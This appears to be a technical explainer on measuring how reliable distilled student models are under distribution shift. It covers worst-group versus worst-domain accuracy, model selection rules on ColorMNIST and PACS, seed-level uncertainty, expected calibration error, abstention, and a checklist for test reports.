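Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAugment improves on vanilla distillation by 1.83%. This is a relative gain, equal to a rise of 1.03 percentage points in the mean score over their five datasets, from 56.29% to 57.32%. About a sixth of that rise comes from ColorMNIST, where the score is doubtful, and the score on DomainNet falls even though the mean rises.

A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the student's errors on some datasets than on others. The 2.4-point gain on PACS removes 13% of its errors, while the 0.9-point gain on ColorMNIST removes 1%.

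One unusual dataset can reverse a ranking. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using test-domain data, invariant risk minimisation averaged 69.2% accuracy over seven datasets and ordinary training averaged 68.9%. Without ColorMNIST, ordinary training leads by 70.7% to 69.0%.

Their ColorMNIST scores are averages over three environments, each used in turn as the test domain. Ordinary training scores 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%, which gives an average of 52.0% that looks like guessing. Only the 10.0% comes from the environment with reversed colours, so it is the one to compare with ShiftKD's scores.

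### Two meanings of "worst group"

Researchers often report worst-group accuracy to show weaknesses that an average hides, but they define the groups differently. Zhang and colleagues use the lowest accuracy across domains. For images, Cheng and colleagues group test examples by label and shortcut, with blond men as one group, and report the lowest group accuracy.

The two definitions can favour different students. Suppose two students have to tell dogs from horses, and the test has the same number of images of each kind listed in the table. The scores are made up.

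| Test images | Student A, photographs (%) | Student A, paintings (%) | Student B, photographs (%) | Student B, paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs indoors | 98 | 96 | 92 | 74 |
| Dogs outdoors | 62 | 58 | 88 | 66 |
| Horses indoors | 64 | 62 | 88 | 72 |
| Horses outdoors | 96 | 96 | 92 | 72 |
| Average | 80 | 78 | 90 | 71 |

Both students do worse on paintings, where A scores 78% and B scores 71%, so A has the higher worst-domain score. Among pairings of label and background, both do worst on dogs outdoors, where A averages 60% and B averages 77%, so B has the higher worst-pairing score. The developers need both measures to see that student A relies on the background and student B struggles with a new style.

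On CelebA-Blond, worst-domain accuracy is the same as average accuracy because there is only one test environment. A student that classified 98% of blond women and non-blond men correctly, but only 70% of the other two groups, would score 84% on both measures. The vanilla student's actual score of 84.6% doesn't show whether it has a similar gap between groups.

On PACS, the worst domain is more informative. These are the scores for ShiftKD's ResNet-18 with and without vanilla distillation:

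| Unseen domain | Undistilled (%) | Vanilla student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| Cartoons | 72.0 | 78.1 |
| Photographs | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Sketches | 59.7 | 69.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 81.1 |

Accuracy on the worst domain improves by 9.7 points, almost twice the average improvement. The student still misclassifies three in ten sketches, which matters more to the app's users than its average accuracy of 81.1%.

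The lowest group score is also more affected by chance than the average. Each group in the CelebA-Blond test has 362 images, so if the true accuracy on a group is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the true accuracy were 80% in all four groups, the lowest measured score would still be about 78% on average. It would be even lower if the groups were smaller or there were more of them.

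### How the choice of model changes the score

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a search over settings produces many runs. Researchers have to choose one network to test, and every rule for choosing it depends on an assumption about the shift.

| Selection rule | Validation data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | Held-out examples from every training domain | The test data resemble the training data |
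| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn, with a model trained on the others | The test domain differs from the training domains much as they differ from one another |
| Separate validation domain | A domain used for neither training nor testing | A model that copes with this domain will cope with the test domain |
| Test-domain | Labelled examples from the test distribution | The developer can obtain such examples |

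Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. They regard selecting a model on test-domain data as invalid for benchmarking, and recommend that anyone who does it say so and limit access to that data. In their own test-domain selection, they evaluated only the final checkpoint, once for each of 20 random hyperparameter settings.

The next table shows their scores on the ColorMNIST environment with reversed colours.

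| Algorithm | Training-domain (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Test-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 10.1 | 10.0 | 65.2 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 37.4 |
| MMD | 10.5 | 22.8 | 50.2 |

Training-domain selection favours networks that use colour as a shortcut, because colour alone gives higher accuracy than shape alone on held-out training images. Invariant risk minimisation may have produced good networks here, but this selection rule discards them.

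Leaving out one training environment doesn't help, because colour predicts the label similarly in both. A network trained on one can use colour successfully on the other.

Selecting a model on the test domain can also mislead. MMD scored 50.2%, with a standard error of 0.3, which is about what guessing would give, so this rule may have picked a network that had learned almost nothing. Such a network would still beat ordinary training, which scored 30.0%.

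These results help explain why Ye and colleagues report ColorMNIST scores of 29.9% for ordinary training and 60.2% for invariant risk minimisation, while ShiftKD's students score 10% to 15%. Ye and colleagues used test-domain selection for this dataset because, under correlation shift, very high training accuracy often goes with low test accuracy. ShiftKD used training-domain selection throughout.

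The studies differ in other ways too. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer network without a teacher on 14-by-14-pixel images and searched over 20 settings, while ShiftKD's student is a ResNet-18 trained on 28-by-28 images. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 10.0% and 30.0% for ordinary training by changing only the selection rule, nearly matching both benchmarks' figures, so the rule probably accounts for most of the difference. ShiftKD's selection rule would have passed over a student that used shape, so we cannot tell from ShiftKD's scores whether distillation ever produced one.

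The selection rule matters less on PACS, where ordinary training scored 85.7% with training-domain selection, 83.3% with leave-one-domain-out and 87.1% with test-domain selection. These gaps are still larger than most of the differences between distillation losses in ShiftKD, so comparing papers that use different rules could easily rank two methods in the wrong order.

A separate validation domain is a reasonable compromise. For NICO, Ye and colleagues selected models using a validation set with 50 images of each pairing of class and background, so the background did not help predict the class. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a validation domain where the shortcut is weaker than in training but stronger than in the test. Both approaches require knowing what the shortcut is.

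*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) selects models with a different objective instead of validation accuracy. The objective is computed on held-out data from the training domains, so it needs no extra domain. On ColorMNIST, selecting models by this objective consistently gave better models than selecting them by training-domain accuracy.

The app's developers can choose a student using labelled drawings, as long as they test it on other drawings. If 20 students are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The final test should use drawings by different children. It will then measure how well the app handles children's drawings, but not how well it would handle another new style, such as clip art. To measure that, the developers would need a style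 they had not used for training or for choosing the student.

### How precise are the scores?

ShiftKD's scores are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations. For two methods with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ seeds each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

On PACS, vanilla distillation scores 81.12 ± 0.65 and neuron selectivity transfer scores 82.05 ± 0.32, a difference of 0.93 points with a standard error of 0.42. With only three seeds each, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side, so the true difference could be from −0.2 to 2.1 points. RandAugment scores 83.00 ± 0.61, a clear improvement over vanilla of 1.88 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.3.

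The one-standard-deviation ranges for neuron selectivity transfer and vanilla barely overlap. With three seeds per method, this test can't show a clear difference between any two methods whose ranges overlap. The two methods may still differ, because three seeds are too few to detect a one-point difference between scores that vary this much.

Comparing many methods also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. ShiftKD tests 15 alternatives to the vanilla loss. If none were better, there would still be a roughly 30% chance that at least one would seem clearly better on a given dataset. Readers also need to know whether the number after a ± sign is a standard deviation or a standard error. Ye and colleagues report standard errors, which are smaller than standard deviations by a factor of 1.7 when there are three runs.

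Varying the random seed captures only some of the uncertainty. ShiftKD reports no spread for its teacher, so its results don't show how much a student would change if the teacher were retrained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, so their error bars include random variation from the hyperparameter search.

ShiftKD reports apparently identical baselines twice, once in the main comparison and once in the experiment with invariant risk minimisation. Comparing the two sets of results suggests how large the unreported uncertainty could be.

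| | ColorMNIST, main | ColorMNIST, second | OfficeHome, main | OfficeHome, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (%) | 11.93 | 23.77 | 70.74 | 70.23 |
| Undistilled (%) | 11.01 | 10.23 | 63.47 | 63.45 |
| Vanilla student (%) | 12.86 | 10.28 | 65.44 | 64.75 |
| Gap (points) | −0.93 | 13.49 | 5.30 | 5.48 |
| Gain (points) | 1.85 | 0.05 | 1.97 | 1.30 |

On ColorMNIST, the student is slightly better than its teacher in one experiment and 13 points worse in the other. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have retrained the networks with other settings. On OfficeHome, the vanilla student's two scores differ by 0.7 points, and no alternative loss in the main comparison beats vanilla by more than 0.5 points. Differences of less than a point between methods in ShiftKD are therefore not a good reason to choose one over another.

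The size of the test set also limits precision. On 300 drawings, a student with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 2.6 points. When two students classify the same drawings, developers can compare them more precisely by counting only the drawings that one student gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 40 of these and student A is right on 26, A leads by 12 drawings, or 4 points. The standard error of that lead is the square root of 40, about 6.3 drawings, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

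### Expected calibration error

A student that is often wrong about drawings can still be useful if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

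Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin.

Suppose the app classifies 100 drawings. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11$$

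Calibration errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose 50 answers have 75% confidence and 85% accuracy, and another 50 have 85% confidence and 75% accuracy. If the two sets are in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. If they share one bin from 70% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 80% and the ECE is zero. Errors also cancel if a bin mixes photographs, on which the student is underconfident, with drawings, on which it is overconfident. The developers should therefore compute ECE separately for each domain.

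Using many bins can instead inflate the ECE, because the accuracy in each small bin varies by chance. With 300 drawings in 15 equal bins, each bin has only 20 answers, and even a perfectly calibrated student with 80% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.07. Five bins of 60 would reduce this to about 0.04.

Readers can also quickly check a published ECE against the model's average confidence and accuracy. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between the two, because errors in different bins can cancel in that gap but not in ECE.

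### Why calibration on familiar data says little

Zhang and colleagues found that ECE on validation data was only weakly related to accuracy on test data. ColorMNIST shows why, because two networks can both have a validation ECE of zero there and still differ widely in test accuracy. A network that uses only colour, with a constant confidence of 85%, is right on 85% of the pooled validation images, so its ECE is zero. On the test images it is right 10% of the time, and its ECE is 0.75. A network that uses only shape, with a confidence of 75%, has an ECE of zero on both sets.

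Computing the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each training environment would distinguish the colour network from the shape network. The colour network would have an ECE of 0.05 in each environment, while the shape network's would remain zero. The penalty in invariant risk minimisation uses the same difference between confidence and accuracy. On a small dataset, however, a difference of 0.05 would be hard to tell from chance.

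Zhang and colleagues also describe a strong negative correlation between accuracy and ECE, although their figure's caption, which may refer to validation ECE, calls it weak. Some of the strong correlation would exist even if no student adjusted its confidence to the shift. If two students are both 95% confident on average, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs must be at least 0.15 and 0.25, so the more accurate student tends to look better calibrated.

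### Do students inherit their teachers' calibration?

A student that matched its teacher's probabilities on every input would have the same ECE. Real students don't match them that well, and a student that copies its teacher's confidence but not its accuracy becomes overconfident. If the teacher is 90% confident about drawings and right 90% of the time, a student that is equally confident but right only 70% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.20 on them. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that the usual distillation loss transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

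*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) measured this on familiar images. The student, a MobileNet with about 2.6 million parameters, learned CIFAR-100 from the teacher's outputs alone.

| Teacher | Teacher's ECE | Vanilla student's ECE | ECE of student distilled with Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
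| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.036 |

The vanilla student of the best-calibrated teacher had eight times its teacher's ECE, so good calibration did not fully transfer. Mixup reduced the ECE for three of the four teachers. The exception was ConvNeXt-Tiny, which was underconfident, as were its students. Raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 10 lowered the ViT-B/16 student's ECE from 0.032 to 0.016 but raised the ConvNeXt-Tiny student's from 0.036 to 0.067, presumably because it made an underconfident student even less confident.

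On ImageNet, a student of ConvNeXt-Tiny was more accurate than its teacher (69.5% against 65.9%) but less well calibrated (ECE of 0.194 against 0.152).

It is less certain how much distillation improved on undistilled networks, because two of the baseline ECEs are impossible. On ImageNet, Medina and colleagues give the undistilled network an average confidence of 86.0% and an accuracy of 70.1%, so its ECE must be at least the difference, 0.159, but they report 0.127. On CIFAR-10, an average confidence of 98.6% and an accuracy of 96.4% limit the ECE to about 0.05, but they report 0.107, and the claimed tenfold reduction depends on that figure.

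Language models can pass severe overconfidence on to their students. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher was 74.5% confident on multiple-choice questions and right on 44.7%. Its vanilla student was 48% confident and right on 26.6%. The paper proposes training a small classifier, or probe, on the teacher's internal features and distilling the probe's answers instead. The student trained this way was 35.5% confident and right on 29.4%, making it more accurate and much less overconfident than the vanilla student.

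Calibrating the teacher before distillation may also help. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 17 teachers and found a strong correlation between a teacher's calibration error and its student's accuracy. Reducing the teacher's calibration error with an existing method improved the student.

None of these figures measures calibration under a known shift. Cheng and colleagues come closer, although they compared distributions of predicted probabilities, which is weaker evidence of poor calibration than ECE would be. Their teachers became less confident on shifted data, but distillation did not transfer this drop in confidence to the students. Distilled models also tended to be more confident than the same models trained without a teacher, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may explain why distillation did not improve accuracy on shifted data.

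A student can also be well calibrated against its teacher's answers but not against the correct ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares language-model students with both the true data and the teacher. When students were trained only on the teacher's top answer, 80% confidence meant about an 80% chance of agreeing with the teacher. If the teacher is often wrong about drawings, that confidence is of little use for judging whether the student is right about them.

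### Knowing when not to answer

The app could decline to answer when its confidence is low. If it answers for all 100 drawings above, it gets 72 right. If it answers only when its confidence exceeds 80%, it answers for 60 drawings and gets 48 right, so its accuracy rises from 72% to 80% while the share of drawings it answers for falls to 60%. The developers should report both the accuracy and the share answered.

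ECE alone does not show whether abstaining will work. A student that gave every drawing the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help decide which drawings to decline. The developers can often correct general overconfidence by rescaling the logits, using a few labelled drawings. In a two-class problem, this doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so any wrong answers that were among the most confident still are.

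Direct evidence on distilled students is scarce. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained language-model students on Amazon reviews and tested whether they were less certain about text from other sources. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a random shifted text gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. In one comparison, ordinary softmax probabilities scored 0.45, so they did not help detect the shift. A student that produces a distribution over possible class probabilities, instead of a single set, did better, by an amount that depended on the data.

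Detecting shifted text is also different from detecting likely mistakes. An app that declined every drawing would have a perfect AUROC at detecting shift, but it would be useless to a child who draws.

The student still has to be good even when a method guarantees reliability. Some methods return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* notes that the sets are valid but uninformative if the student is weak. For example, the app might have to list dog, horse, elephant and giraffe for a single child's drawing.

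The problem could be worse for agents, which take many steps to complete a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that small imitation errors accumulate, so student and teacher end up in different situations. An uncertainty estimate fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic in situations that only the teacher can handle. On-policy distillation might reduce the problem, since the student trains on situations it creates, but the survey found no study that tested this.

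### Comparing the student with its teacher and baseline

Accuracy and calibration describe the student alone. To find out what went wrong in distillation, the developers can sort the test drawings by which network got them right. Here is a made-up example with 100 drawings:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 60 | 20 |
| Teacher wrong | 5 | 15 |

On 100 drawings, the teacher scores 80% and the student 65%. The 15-point gap is the difference between the 20 drawings that only the teacher recognised and the 5 that only the student did. Training the student on images like those 20 could help, because the teacher would label them correctly. For the 15 that both got wrong, the developers need human labels or a better teacher.

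The two networks agree on the 60% of drawings that both classify correctly, plus any on which they make the same mistake. High agreement can therefore come from shared errors, as it would on ColorMNIST if both networks used only colour. Cheng and colleagues found that their larger text students agreed with a large teacher more on familiar data than on shifted data, while their smallest students agreed with it more on shifted data. Low agreement on shifted data is a warning if the teacher is accurate there, but high agreement alone does not show that the student is reliable.

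The drop in a student's accuracy from familiar to shifted data can also be misleading. Suppose an undistilled network scores 80% on familiar data and 60% on shifted data, while the distilled student scores 84% and 60%. The student's drop is 24 points instead of 20, although it is no worse on either kind of data. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on average, which is part of why they call undistilled models less biased. Comparing the teacher-student gap on familiar and shifted data is more useful because it shows whether the student loses more of the teacher's ability when the data change.

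The measured gain from distillation depends heavily on how well the undistilled baseline is trained. Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PACS from labels alone, using the same selection rule as ShiftKD. It scored 81.5%, slightly more than ShiftKD's vanilla distilled student, so a baseline this strong would have erased that student's 5.1-point gain. However, Ye and colleagues also used augmentation and searched over 20 settings, and ShiftKD's student reached 83.2% with crops and flips. Distillation may therefore still have helped on PACS, but by closer to two points than five. On OfficeHome, the two baselines score almost the same (63.3% and 63.5%), so ShiftKD's two-point gain there is more credible.

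### A minimum test report

A report with the following contents would let a reader judge whether a student is reliable:

1. Results for both kinds of shift. For the phone app, these would be children's drawings, and photographs of animals in unusual places with equal numbers of each label and background. ColorMNIST alone is not enough for correlation shift.
2. Scores for the teacher, an undistilled student and a vanilla student alongside the proposed one. All the students should have the same architecture, starting weights and augmentation, the same number of training steps and the same number of settings tried.
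3. The selection rule, including which data it used, how many models it compared and whether any of the data came from the test domain.
4. Accuracy for each domain and for each pairing of label and suspected shortcut, with the number of test images. Each score needs a standard deviation over at least three seeds, and preferably more, with a note of whether the teacher was retrained for each.
5. Average confidence, accuracy and ECE for each shifted test set, with the number of bins. If the app can decline to answer, the report should also give the share of images it answers and its accuracy on them, using a confidence threshold fixed before the test.
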